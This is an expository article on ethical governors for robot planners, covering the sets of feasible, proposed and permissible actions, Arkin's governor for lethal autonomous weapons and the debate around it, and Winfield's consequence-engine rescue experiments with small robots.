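# Ethical governors for robot planners: vetoing plans and demanding more options

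## What a planner leaves out and what a governor does

An ethical governor is part of a robot's software that checks proposed actions against ethical rules before the robot carries them out, and can block, replace or rank them. The proposals come from a planner, which searches for actions, or sequences of actions, that reach a goal. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit the first implementation to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed it to veto unlawful uses of force by autonomous weapons. Later governors have run on small humanoid robots in laboratories, mostly to keep a person away from a hazard.

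A robot stands on an open floor with two objects, A and B, on the far side. A is dangerous, and a person who does not know this is walking towards it. The robot's controller proposes walking to A or walking to B, but neither would keep the person from harm. The robot could prevent the harm by reaching a point on the person's path first, so that the person stops. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, reports a test of this case with a second robot standing in for the person. The governor averted the harm by adding interception points to the list of options. Better ethical rules would not have helped a governor that could only choose between A and B.

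### Why planners search only part of what is possible

Most robot controllers can be described as having three layers. The top layer sets goals, such as "Deliver the package to room 221", an example from *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017). The middle layer breaks the goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom layer turns each task into motor actions, such as raising the arm or turning the wrist. Lower layers usually have to run faster. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose planner produces a trajectory about 10 times a second, while the flight controller that follows it runs about 200 times a second.

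A governor can sit at any of these levels. Vanderelst and Winfield would in principle let it check goals, tasks and actions alike, whereas Bremner and colleagues put it between the task layer and the action layer, where it receives candidate tasks and passes one down. The position matters because each layer limits the options of the layer below. A governor that reads only motor commands can stop an arm, but only after the goal layer has picked room 221 over every other errand.

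The narrowing is hard to avoid. A robot that has five manoeuvres (go straight, turn left, turn right, slow down, stop) and plans six steps ahead has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible plans. A seventh step makes it 78,125, and ten manoeuvres over six steps make a million. A planner that must answer 10 times a second would have 6.4 microseconds to simulate and check each of the 15,625. Real robots can turn by any angle and stop at any point, so the true number of plans has no limit. Reif proved in 1979 that even a basic version of the problem, moving a rigid object like a piano past obstacles, is PSPACE-hard, which means that no known method solves it in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. According to *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2010), the result strongly suggested that planners guaranteed to find a path whenever one exists would be unsuitable for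 practical use.

So planners run an efficiency-limited search, examining only a sample of the options. The basic method in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) is typical. The planner draws candidate control signals at random around a reference signal, simulates the robot's motion under each, discards any trajectory with a predicted safety violation, and ranks the rest by cost. Because the draws cluster around the reference, the planner is very unlikely to consider an action that differs greatly from it. Sampling also provides a weaker guarantee, probabilistic completeness, which means that if a solution exists, the chance of failing to find it approaches zero as the number of samples goes to infinity. This does not ensure that a robot with only a tenth of a second to plan will find a solution.

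### Feasible, proposed and permissible

The feasible set, F, is everything the robot could do in its situation. The proposed set, P, is the part of F that the planner passes on for checking. The permissible set, G, is the part of F that the governor's rules allow. "Permissible" here means only that the rules allow an action, and the rules may be bad. Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics as a test code while conceding that the laws have obvious shortcomings. In the opening case, P is {walk to A, walk to B}, F includes walking to any point the robot can reach, and G includes walking to the points where the robot would stop the person in time.

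Three situations can arise:

- P contains a permissible action. The governor approves it and the robot acts.
- P contains no permissible action but F does. The planner has missed it.
- F contains no permissible action. Everything the robot can do breaks a rule, and the most anyone can ask for is the least harmful option.

A governor that receives only P cannot tell whether the planner missed an acceptable option or none exists. Either way, every plan it tests fails. If a barrier across the floor cut the robot off from the person's path but left the routes to A and B clear, P would still be {walk to A, walk to B}, with the same predicted outcomes and verdicts. A governor whose output depends on P alone must therefore respond the same way with or without the barrier. But the robot should keep searching only if there is no barrier, because otherwise there is nothing to find and the search uses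 up time while the person gets closer to A. A governor with its own map and sensor data could work out which situation it was in, but only by repeating some of the planner's search.

The second limit concerns harm. Write h(a) for the harm that action a would do. Every member of P is also a member of F, so

min {h(a) : a in P} ≥ min {h(a) : a in F}.

No action on the planner's list, P, can be less harmful than the least harmful actions available in F, and P matches them only if the planner happened to include one of those. More accurate predictions or better rules do not close this gap, because the governor still chooses from P. The gap can also exist when nothing seems wrong, because the governor may approve a permissible action from P while a less harmful one in F goes unexamined.

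Planners can miss valid plans that exist. Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra (2026), in *Waypoints Matter*, give some evidence of how often this happens in driving, using a test of validity based on engineering criteria, with no ethical rules. Their planner generates 4,000 candidate trajectories per query, each ending at a target point on the road ahead, and they varied only the placement of the targets. With evenly spaced targets, the number of queries that produced no valid trajectory averaged 391 over the spacings they tried and fell to 331 at the most reliable spacing. Because the queries were the same throughout, on average at least 60 of the 391 failures were cases where a valid trajectory existed and the planner missed it. The counts don't show how many of the other 331 queries had a valid trajectory.

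Motion planning researchers have worked on that ambiguity for years, though for collision-free plans rather than permissible ones. According to the review *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2023), sampling planners often cannot deal with infeasible problems, though some can give a probabilistic estimate of infeasibility after going for a while without finding a useful new sample. *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) presents a firmer test, which traces the boundaries of obstacles in the space of a robot arm's joint positions and checks whether a boundary separates the start from the goal. If one does, no path exists, and the method also identifies the obstacles responsible. It took seconds for arms with four degrees of freedom and just under four minutes for arms with five. The certificate still depends on the resolution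 of the tracing, because a coarse one can miss a narrow passage. Four minutes is a long time when somebody is walking towards a hazard, and most ethical rules are harder to write down than "do not touch the obstacle".

### How a shortlist misses

Suppose 2% of the 15,625 plans, about 312, are permissible. If the planner passes on 50 plans drawn at random, each has a 0.98 probability of being impermissible, so the probability that all 50 are impermissible is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 200 random plans, that probability falls to 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

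These numbers are invented, and the results depend mostly on the 2%. If only one plan in a thousand is permissible (about 16 in all), a random sample of 200 will miss all of them 82% of the time. Still, the example shows how strongly a failed search can suggest that no plan is permissible. Suppose that beforehand it is equally likely that 2% of the plans are permissible and that none are. After 50 random plans have all failed, there is still a 27% chance that permissible plans exist and the planner has missed them. After 200, the chance is under 2%. Tests on a real planner show the same flattening in *Hierarchical Trajectory Planning of Floating-Base Multi-Link Robot for Maneuvering in Confined Environments* (2026), where raising the number of candidates per step from 10 to 60 increased the success rate on 20 test missions until it levelled off.

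But a real shortlist is rarely a random sample. Planners tend to rank plans by time, distance or energy and keep the best few, which can be much worse than choosing at random. For a robot on its way to B, stepping into someone's path is a detour that doesn't help it get there, so plans that include it rank near the bottom. If all 312 permissible plans are in the slower half, the fastest 50 will include none of them, and neither will the fastest 200 or the fastest 5,000.

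Caution also slows the search, before any ranking happens. In one set of tests in *Passage-traversing optimal path planning with sampling-based algorithms* (2025), requiring a minimum clearance from obstacles lengthened planning by 9.5% to 46.2% as the obstacles got denser, because the requirement shrinks the space where the planner can find usable samples. A planner with a fixed time limit will tend to find fewer paths that stay well clear of obstacles.

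Ranked lists also contain near-duplicates. Top-k planning is the task of finding the k best plans by the planner's own measure, and in a drone example from *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022), two of the resulting plans visit the same two places in opposite orders. Suppose 2% of plans are permissible, and a list of 50 contains ten different plans in five orderings each. If the order makes no difference to the harm, the chance that randomly drawn plans include nothing permissible is 0.98¹⁰, about 82%, compared with 36% for 50 distinct plans. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) includes one remedy, a version of the task that treats plans with the same actions in a different order as equivalent, so that one can represent them all. But designers don't always give variety much priority. When Barbera and colleagues scored their driving planner,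 they gave 70% of the weight to finding any valid trajectory and 2% to diversity, which they measured as the spread of trajectory lengths.

Ranking can also help. If the cost function already penalizes passing close to people, the low-cost plans will be the gentle ones, and the 50 top-ranked plans will be better than 50 random ones. But then somebody has built ethics into the planner. Dennis and Fisher noticed this in an earlier Bristol robot, whose controller gave the governor only a handful of options for practical reasons. They argued that the controller must have been using ethical considerations implicitly to come up with useful ones. Vanderelst and Winfield, who built that robot, defend the short list because it keeps the robot responsive. They also cite a study of human decision-making in which, according to the best-fitting model, people weighed no more than two or three strategies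 at once.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers built ethical considerations into how it works. Examples include a cash machine that must give out the right amount and a cockpit device that warns of an approaching aircraft. A governor is meant to be an explicit ethical agent, which applies general principles to its situation to work out what to do.

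### Veto, override, replanning and new options

Governors differ in what they do when a proposal fails. The simplest response is a veto, which removes proposals from P and adds none. If the governor vetoes both A and B in the opening case, the robot stands still while the person walks on. Bremner and colleagues think a veto is insufficient because Asimov's first law also forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction, and blocking proposals cannot satisfy that requirement.

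An override makes the robot do something other than what its planner chose. The substitute can be another member of P, such as the option with the best score, or a fallback action fixed in advance, such as stopping. A fallback needs no search, so it is always ready in time, but its designer chose it without knowing the situation. Stopping is sensible when the robot is about to hit someone, for example, but it doesn't help when the robot should be intercepting that person.

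When the governor requests replanning, the planner searches again. How much this helps depends on the planner. One that samples at random draws new samples each time, so four rounds of 50 are as good as a single list of 200. In the example above, that reduces the chance of missing every permissible plan from 36% to 2%. A deterministic planner that isn't told why its plans failed will return the same plans. Each round also takes time, during which the hazard continues.

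Finally, the governor can generate new options itself, as in the interception experiment. These can come from parts of F that the planner never examined, and the planner doesn't have to change. Bremner and colleagues prefer this to making the controller list every option. They think listing everything is workable only in very constrained settings, such as a small floor divided into a grid, and would prevent engineers from testing the governor separately from the rest of the controller. But a generator is itself a small planner, so it also prunes options. Theirs proposes three points at a time, to keep the robot responsive, and picks them with a rule of thumb written for that one scenario.

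## Blocking an action and asking for a new plan: Arkin's governor, 2007 to 2012

Ronald Arkin published the first version of this design in 2007, in a project funded by the US Army Research Office. The project's hypothesis was that armed robots could eventually behave more humanely in war than soldiers do, if a component kept their actions within the laws of war. By 2009, Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan had a prototype of that component running in simulation. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes a slightly revised version.

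### A gate in front of the actuators

The robot's software has a slow part that plans the mission and a fast part, the behavioural controller, that turns sensor readings into responses. Arkin's governor comes after both, between the controller and the actuators, which physically carry out commands. It examines any response that involves lethal force. It receives one response at a time, so the proposed set P has a single member.

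Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor for the steam engine. In Watt's device, spinning weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve, which keeps the speed within set bounds. Arkin wanted his governor to keep a robot's actions within ethical bounds. The analogy is loose, because Watt's governor adjusts the steam continuously, whereas Arkin's mostly either permits an action or blocks it.

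The governor works in two stages. The first, evidential reasoning, turns data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". The second, constraint application, compares those statements with a stored list of rules. Each rule has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a description that people can read, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical form that the program can evaluate. An attack would break the prohibition on attacking cultural property, for instance, if the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

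Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's own instructions on when its forces may fight in a particular mission. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The governor permits force only if

(no active prohibition is violated) and (at least one active obligation is satisfied).

A governor with no obligations loaded would therefore block every attack, and adding a prohibition can only make it stricter. Before checking obligations and prohibitions, the algorithm requires that commanders have authorized force, that there is a military need for it, that somebody has accepted responsibility, and that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.

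The rule restricts force but guards less well against missing information. If the robot's data do not include a cemetery, no statement about a nearby landmark appears, and the governor finds no violation. The governor can therefore permit an attack it should forbid, even when its logic is sound.

### What follows a veto

When the governor blocks an attack, it replaces the command with the null response (no use of force). In the 2009 prototype, the robot then resumed its mission. The 2012 design also allows the governor to substitute an acceptable alternative. In both versions, the governor notifies the planner so that it can revise the immediate tactics or the whole mission, and warns the human operator. The notice names the violated rule.

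Naming the violated rule in the veto notice could keep a deterministic planner from returning the same plan. For example, if the rule forbids attacking a target too close to a cemetery, the planner could search for plans in which the target is farther away. But the design leaves open how the planner should use the notice. The published algorithm also triggers replanning only when a prohibition caused the veto. If no obligation calls for force, or if every way of attacking would do too much harm, the robot continues its mission. The designers wanted the governor to work on purely reactive robots too, which have no planner to receive the notice.

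The design includes two ready-made alternatives to an attack. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces so they can take the target prisoner. If the robot is not certain enough about a target, it could change its behaviour to get better evidence.

A veto suits this robot better than the one in the opening case, where the person came to harm if the robot did nothing. Here the governor guards against harm from the robot's own attack. Blocking the attack prevents that harm, though it would not help anyone the attack would have protected.

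### A search for ways of using force

Once an attack has passed both tests, the governor looks for a way to carry it out with less harm to civilians. Arkin based this step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to try to reduce civilian deaths rather than merely tolerate them as a side effect. The governor goes through different means of attack and different ways of using each, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the harm from the rest. It already widens the search, because these alternatives don't have to come from the controller, which may have sent only a general command to attack. Arkin and colleagues write that the robot evaluates more options than a typical soldier might consider, though they give no measurement of what soldiers consider.

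The governor's search is incomplete, so it may not find the least harmful attack. The 2009 algorithm starts with the most effective means and finds the least harmful way of using it. If the expected harm is within the limit for that target, the search stops there. Otherwise it moves to a less effective means and tries again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 5 and that the least harmful use of the first means would do 4 units of harm, while that of the second would do 1. The search returns the first and never examines the second.

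The governor searches only after it has found force obligatory, and this restricts the search more. It compares ways of attacking with each other, but not with following the target or waiting until the target has moved away from buildings. Arkin and colleagues put "none" at one end of the range of responses, but their algorithm reaches it only when every way of attacking has failed. The least harmful attack on the governor's list can still be much worse than the least harmful action in F.

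### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group tested the prototype in its own mission simulator. An unmanned aircraft flew a set route and could attack enemy groups inside marked zones. The designers set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop. They expected a real system's controller to have its own ethical limits. In Arkin's full architecture, a separate component applies such limits inside each of the robot's behaviours before the result reaches the governor, as Arkin explained to Weng in *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017).

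In the first scenario, loosely based on a real event, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside one of the zones. The controller ordered an attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported to the planner which rule prohibited it. The scenario ended there, so it demonstrates the veto but not the replanning.

In the second scenario the aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi close by. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy, and one rule required the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The search then rejected any option that would damage the hospital, which the laws of war protect, or the apartment building, where the toll would be too high for a target of that importance. It found an option that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Every option carried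 some risk to civilians, and the governor approved this one.

That approval depended on the convoy's rating for military importance. The prototype rated each target from 1 to 5, and a table gave the civilian harm that each rating could justify. The convoy's rating of 2 allowed a low level of harm. If the rating had been 1, which allowed none, the governor would have blocked the attack with the same evidence and rules. The group described the table's values as purely hypothetical.

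Both scenarios show that the governor's logic works as designed. They can't show how often a governor would make the right decision in a war, because the simulation gave the aircraft the correct identities of the people and objects it observed. The group called accurate target identification a major assumption in 2009, and the 2012 paper concedes that such identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

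### Recognizing civilians and deciding what their lives can be weighed against

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, thought this assumption treated most of the problem as already solved. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) sets out his case for a ban. It argues that robots lack three things they would need to tell fighters from civilians. First, their sensors may detect a human but reveal little else. Second, the laws of war contain no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, because one treaty relies on common sense and another defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. Third, robots have no battlefield awareness or common-sense reasoning to make up for either gap.

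On this view the governor is a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has built. Sharkey also says it has no inference engine, which is an overstatement because the prototype included a logic interpreter. But the interpreter can't recognize a wounded soldier unless another system first supplies the statement that the soldier is wounded. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still asks how anyone could ensure that a robot with such a governor classifies situations correctly.

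The laws of war also require proportionality, meaning that harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military gain. Sharkey divides this into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the means of attack that does the least damage. If 200 children are in a school near the target, software might reduce the number killed to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which Sharkey regards as a qualitative judgement for an accountable human commander.

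The governor's search addresses the easy problem, but the program is given its answer to the hard one in advance, as the importance rating and the table. Arkin told Weng that a human assigns a target's military necessity, which partly meets Sharkey's demand. But in the convoy test the rating came with the mission, so whoever chose it would not have known about the taxi.

Arkin replied to critics in general in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). He described the Georgia Tech work as "baby-steps" and accepted that identifying targets, including recognizing people who can no longer fight, remained an unsolved problem. But he argued that a robot would only have to follow the laws of war better than human soldiers, who commit atrocities. A robot could hold fire when unsure because it need not protect itself, he said, and it would not act from anger or fear.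 Arkin expected this to become possible first in highly specific situations, and later told Weng that such systems belonged in high-intensity wars between states and not in counterinsurgency.

Arkin and Sharkey agreed that the robots of the time could not reliably tell civilians from fighters, but they disagreed about whether future robots could and what to do in the meantime. Sharkey suspected that making this distinction as well as humans do might be computationally intractable, though he allowed that an unforeseen advance could change that. He called for a total ban on developing autonomous lethal targeting. Arkin saw no fundamental scientific barrier. In his 2013 essay, he supported a moratorium until the technology meets international standards but called a ban premature.

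In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, another founder of the arms control committee, raises an objection that better sensors would not answer. He argues that Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist framework, which judges actions by their results. Sparrow thinks conventional standards of respect for persons are enough to justify prohibiting autonomous weapons, even though the theoretical case for calling them evil in themselves is weaker than some critics suppose.

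### Who writes the rules and who can switch them off

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) objects to the idea of a governor itself. He argues that the comparison with the steam engine hides a clash of interests. The owner of an engine wants the governor to work because a runaway engine may wreck itself, but an army may want to carry out the attack that its robot's governor would block. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias adds that impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy, so the military has a reason to install rules that favour its own side, in secret code that outsiders cannot inspect.

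Parts of the design support this. Operators can override each rule with an on-off switch. Changing the stored laws of war, however, requires a special two-key permission, and Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review, which might discourage illegal attacks. But both safeguards are inside the military, and Matthias wanted independent outsiders to design the rules and the public to be able to read them.

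A companion component, the ethical adaptor, keeps a running number called guilt, which rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. As guilt rises, the adaptor takes away the more destructive means of attack, and at a maximum it bars all force until people have reviewed the mission. In Arkin and colleagues' worked example, each civilian death has a weight of 1, a civilian toll one step above the forecast has a weight of 50, and a casualty on the robot's own side has an infinite weight. They call these numbers arbitrary placeholders, so someone would still have to choose the real ones.

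Sharkey compares the guilt variable to a thermostat and thinks "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name, because words like "guilt" and "ethical" lead lawmakers to credit the machine with moral reasoning. Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that the robot feels nothing.

Matthias also told Reisener and Lehr that rules of engagement contradict each other. Arkin quotes two such rules for the Kosovo conflict. One protects civilian objects, while the other, as Matthias reads it, makes any aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target, including airliners. Arkin's algorithm can handle this case because prohibitions come first and no obligation outweighs them. The airliner is safe if the robot recognizes it and somebody has entered the first rule as a prohibition.

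The complaint that the design confuses law with morality and leaves out conscience and dissent is harder to answer. In his 2017 chapter for the UN disarmament office, UNODA, Arkin admits that ethical rules are abstract, open to interpretation and often in conflict, but he treats just war theory as the agreed basis for ethics on the battlefield. That is a reason to use the laws of war as the governor's list of rules, but the list doesn't replace a soldier who refuses an order that the rules permit. Matthias pointed to soldiers who refused to fire on people during the Arab Spring, whereas a governor can refuse only on grounds that somebody has already put in its list.

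### After the project

The project ended around 2010, and Arkin told Weng that nobody had intended the prototype for field use. According to Hyman, Arkin got little or no feedback from the Defense Department and did not know whether it would use the design. In the UNODA chapter, Arkin put battlefield use of such ethical software "a decade or two away". He has also worked with supporters of a ban, including Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, on a 2019 roadmapping exercise on autonomous weapons, cited in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021). Arkin's laboratory has since adapted the governor for a robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers.

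*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) counts Arkin's governor among its closest antecedents but criticises such designs for judging single actions or short plans. It proposes a score that adds up a robot's deviations over a whole course of behaviour. Arkin's guilt variable already added up harm over a mission, but only after attacks had taken place. The governor judged each attack when the controller proposed it, so it could not determine whether a different action several steps earlier would have made the attack unnecessary.

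## Simulating every available action: the consequence engine, 2014

Arkin's governor received one proposed attack at a time and compared it with a list of rules. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory described a "consequence engine", a governor that simulates every action on a list and compares what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby. Standing still is one of the simulated actions, so the engine can predict that someone will come to harm if the robot does nothing.

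### A simulator inside the control system

Roboticists routinely test code in a simulator before running it on a real robot. Alan Winfield had thought ethical robots impossible until 2014. In a talk titled *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) says he changed his mind partly because he realized that this mature technology could run as part of the robot's own control system. The engine contains a model of the surroundings, models of the robot and of other people or robots, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. It runs alongside the real controller, which can work without it. Each cycle goes as follows:

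1. A tracking system supplies everyone's current position and heading, and the engine sets up its simulation to match.
2. The engine simulates the robot carrying out the first action on the list, while each person carries on in a straight line at their current speed.
3. It scores the outcome for the robot and for each person.
4. It repeats this for every other action on the list.
5. A separate piece of logic compares all the scores, and the engine passes the result to the controller.

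In the group's worked example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. Outcomes score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision at 4 and falling into the hole at 10. The robot can move ahead left, straight ahead or ahead right, or it can stand still. Only moving ahead right, into the person's path, keeps the person out of the hole.

### The rule and the weighted sum

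Under the published rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, however small the difference, it chooses an action with the least dangerous outcome for the person, regardless of danger to itself or progress on its errand.

The robot that the group built used a formula instead, because it had to score about 30 actions rather than four hand-picked ones. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, who rebuilt the rule-based version on a small grid to prove properties of it, describe the original formula as a weighted sum of four terms. It can be written as

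score(a) = w₁ × (closeness to the goal) − w₂ × (danger to the robot) − w₃ × (danger to people) + w₄ × (closeness to people in danger).

The robot took the action with the highest score. The last term applied only when the simulation predicted danger to someone, and the group added it to make the robot react faster.

The rule and the sum can give different results. The table below uses the danger scores from the worked example and invented figures for progress towards the goal, and it leaves out the fourth term.

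| Action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Progress | Sum with equal weights | Sum with danger to person doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 5 | **−5** | −15 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 0 | −20 | −30 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 0 | −8 | **−12** |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |

The rule picks ahead right because that action has the lowest danger to the person, 4. The sum with equal weights picks ahead left, so the robot continues on its errand and the person falls into the hole. Doubling the weight on danger to the person makes the sum pick ahead right too, and in this example any weight above 1.5 has the same effect.

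Dennis and colleagues report that the Bristol group chose weights that made the sum behave like the rule. But the weight needed depends on how large the other terms can get. If the action "ahead left" offered 20 units of progress instead of 5, the weight would have to exceed 4. Weights that work in one arena may therefore let the robot sacrifice someone's safety in another, which the rule would never allow.

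### Thirty actions every half second

The group ran the engine on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in a 220 cm by 180 cm arena. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square whose position they gave to the robot. The e-puck's computer was too weak for the simulator, so a laptop ran it and sent the results over WiFi. A motion-capture system tracked the robots.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and the engine restarted every 0.5 seconds, so each cycle could simulate 300 seconds of motion. The group chose to look 10 seconds ahead, which allowed 30 actions per cycle. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have cut that to 15. Looking 5 seconds ahead would have allowed 60, but the robots standing in for people covered 70 cm in 10 seconds, so the warning would have come when they were only about 35 cm from the hole.

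Each action was a move to one point on a grid. Covering the whole arena would have exceeded the simulation budget, so the group placed a grid of 6 by 5 points over one square metre around the hole and the goal, about a quarter of the floor. At the same density, the whole arena would have needed about 120 points, and each cycle would have taken 2 seconds instead of half a second. Dennis and Fisher describe the engine as evaluating all possible actions on a divided-up floor, which is true only of the area the grid covered.

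The search was exhaustive only within a grid that the designers had placed where a rescue would happen. That was sensible for a test, but a robot in a hospital corridor would have no one to place the grid for it. The search also covered only single moves. A plan such as "block the first person, then the second" would have required simulating about 900 pairs of points, which would have taken at least 15 seconds per cycle.

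### One person in danger, then two

In the first trial the robot, A, travelled alone to a goal on the far side of the hole. Heading straight for the goal would have taken it into the hole, but the engine steered it around the edge every time. The second trial added another e-puck, H, as a stand-in for a person. H could not detect the hole and headed towards it. A left its route, moved into H's path and then continued to its goal. H stayed out of the hole in every run. The paper does not give the number of runs in either trial.

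The rescue worked because H had infrared sensors and swerved away from obstacles, which a person looking at a phone might not do. The rescue also depended on the assumption that H would keep going straight. H did not travel in a perfect line, but the engine started again from H's actual position every half second, so the errors shrank as A got closer.

That assumption is weaker when the other party also makes predictions. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a test in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on. In one of five runs, each predicted that the other would continue straight, and both turned into the same space. They briefly sidestepped into each other's way, as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past.

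For the third trial, the group added a second stand-in, H2. H and H2 started facing the hole, at equal distances from it. In 33 runs, A saved both 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times. It saved at least one in 58% of runs and both in 9%. Across all runs, it made 22 of 66 possible rescues.

With only 33 runs, the 58% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 73%. It is also a poor guide to how often such a robot would fail elsewhere, because the group deliberately balanced the two dangers. The group attributes the successes to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one robot first, and A got a head start towards that robot. A more precisely controlled experiment might have produced fewer rescues.

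### Why the robot saved neither

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) writes that there was clearly time to rescue one of the two. The videos showed A starting towards one, turning almost immediately towards the other, and losing the time it needed to reach either. In one failed run, A had detected danger to both by 5.7 seconds, and the engine made about ten decisions between then and 10.5 seconds, when it was too late to rescue either.

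The engine made each of those decisions without a record of which rescue it had begun, so when the two options scored almost equally, a small change in anyone's position could reverse the choice. The paper describes A as trying to rescue both at once. The formula may have contributed to this, because a point between H and H2 is fairly close to each.

The planner problem from the opening case was absent here. A's list included moves that would have saved somebody, and the engine simulated them all. But the engine chose again every half second, so A could switch targets before finishing a rescue. If reaching H takes 2 seconds, A has to keep its first choice through three further decisions. If each decision has a 20% chance of switching A to H2, A reaches H without turning aside only 0.8³ = 51% of the time.

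Faster computing would not necessarily help. The group thought the engine's slowness had contributed to some rescues, because A kept moving towards the first robot in danger until the next cycle began. The switching also occurred when the Bristol laboratory repeated the test with humanoid NAO robots instead of e-pucks. The rescuer changed direction in three of five trials, and Winfield called it "pathologically indecisive".

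### Sticking to a choice

The obvious remedy is for the robot to remember its first decision and keep to it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, dismissed this as "just as bad". That seems too harsh for their own experiment. If there was time to rescue one of the two, a robot that picked either and kept going should have saved at least 33 of the 66 instead of 22. The criticism has more force outside the arena, where conditions change. H might stop on its own while H2 speeds up, and a robot that could not reconsider would keep trying to rescue H, who was already safe.

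Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010) measured both problems in an earlier study, *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*. They simulated agents that had to eat and drink to survive, and could groom each other and explore if they had time left. Agents with no commitment shuttled between food and water and managed 886 useful actions in 5,000 time steps. Agents that stuck with each need until they had built up a reserve managed 3,498, but only 1,028 when the experimenters interrupted each activity five times, because they kept returning to needs they had almost satisfied. Agents that normally persisted but reconsidered after an interruption still managed 2,666.

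A rescue robot could use the same scheme. It would keep heading for H until H was safe, and reconsider only if something happened, such as H turning away or an obstacle blocking the route. The analogy has limits, since a simulated animal that wastes a few steps can eat later, but a robot that does so may be too late to stop a person from falling into a hole.

The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) treats the timing of decisions as a general problem for robots, which become hesitant if they replan after every small motion and slow to react if they commit for too long. It suggests longer commitments when motion is predictable, and quicker checks when uncertainty is high or an action is irreversible. By that standard a rescue calls for frequent checks, and frequent checks are what made A dither. One way out is to check often but switch rarely. The robot would change from its current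 action a to another action b only if

score(b) > score(a) + m,

where m is a fixed margin. Small fluctuations would then leave the choice alone, while a large change would still reverse it. The cost is that the robot sometimes continues with the slightly worse option, and somebody has to decide how much worse is acceptable when the scores stand for danger to people.

Winfield and colleagues left out any rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. That is a good reason not to program a preference for, say, children over adults, but a weaker reason not to make the robot stick with its choice, because it could toss a coin and keep to the result without ranking anyone. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that a robot in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* does this when facing two equal harms. The coin toss wouldn't help unless the robot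 kept to the result, since tossing again every half second would make it dither even more. Treating two people as equal is also an ethical position, though probably an easier one to defend than letting both fall.

### Whether the robot is ethical

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield's short answer was "not very". His longer answer relied on the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who had read the paper and thought the robot followed a limited consequentialist ethics. Almost any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the group could say that the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration without claiming that it chooses the right action all things considered.

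Winfield classed the robot as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme because it predicts and evaluates consequences before it acts. He did not class it as a full ethical agent, which can also justify its judgements. The only full ethical agents he knew of were adult humans of sound mind. The robot could neither depart from its built-in rule nor explain a choice afterwards, and he called it an "ethical zombie". In an interview with Create Digital, he described the laboratory's robots as "safety plus". That seems a better description of the e-puck, which differed from an ordinary hazard-avoiding robot mainly in considering danger to others as well as to itself.

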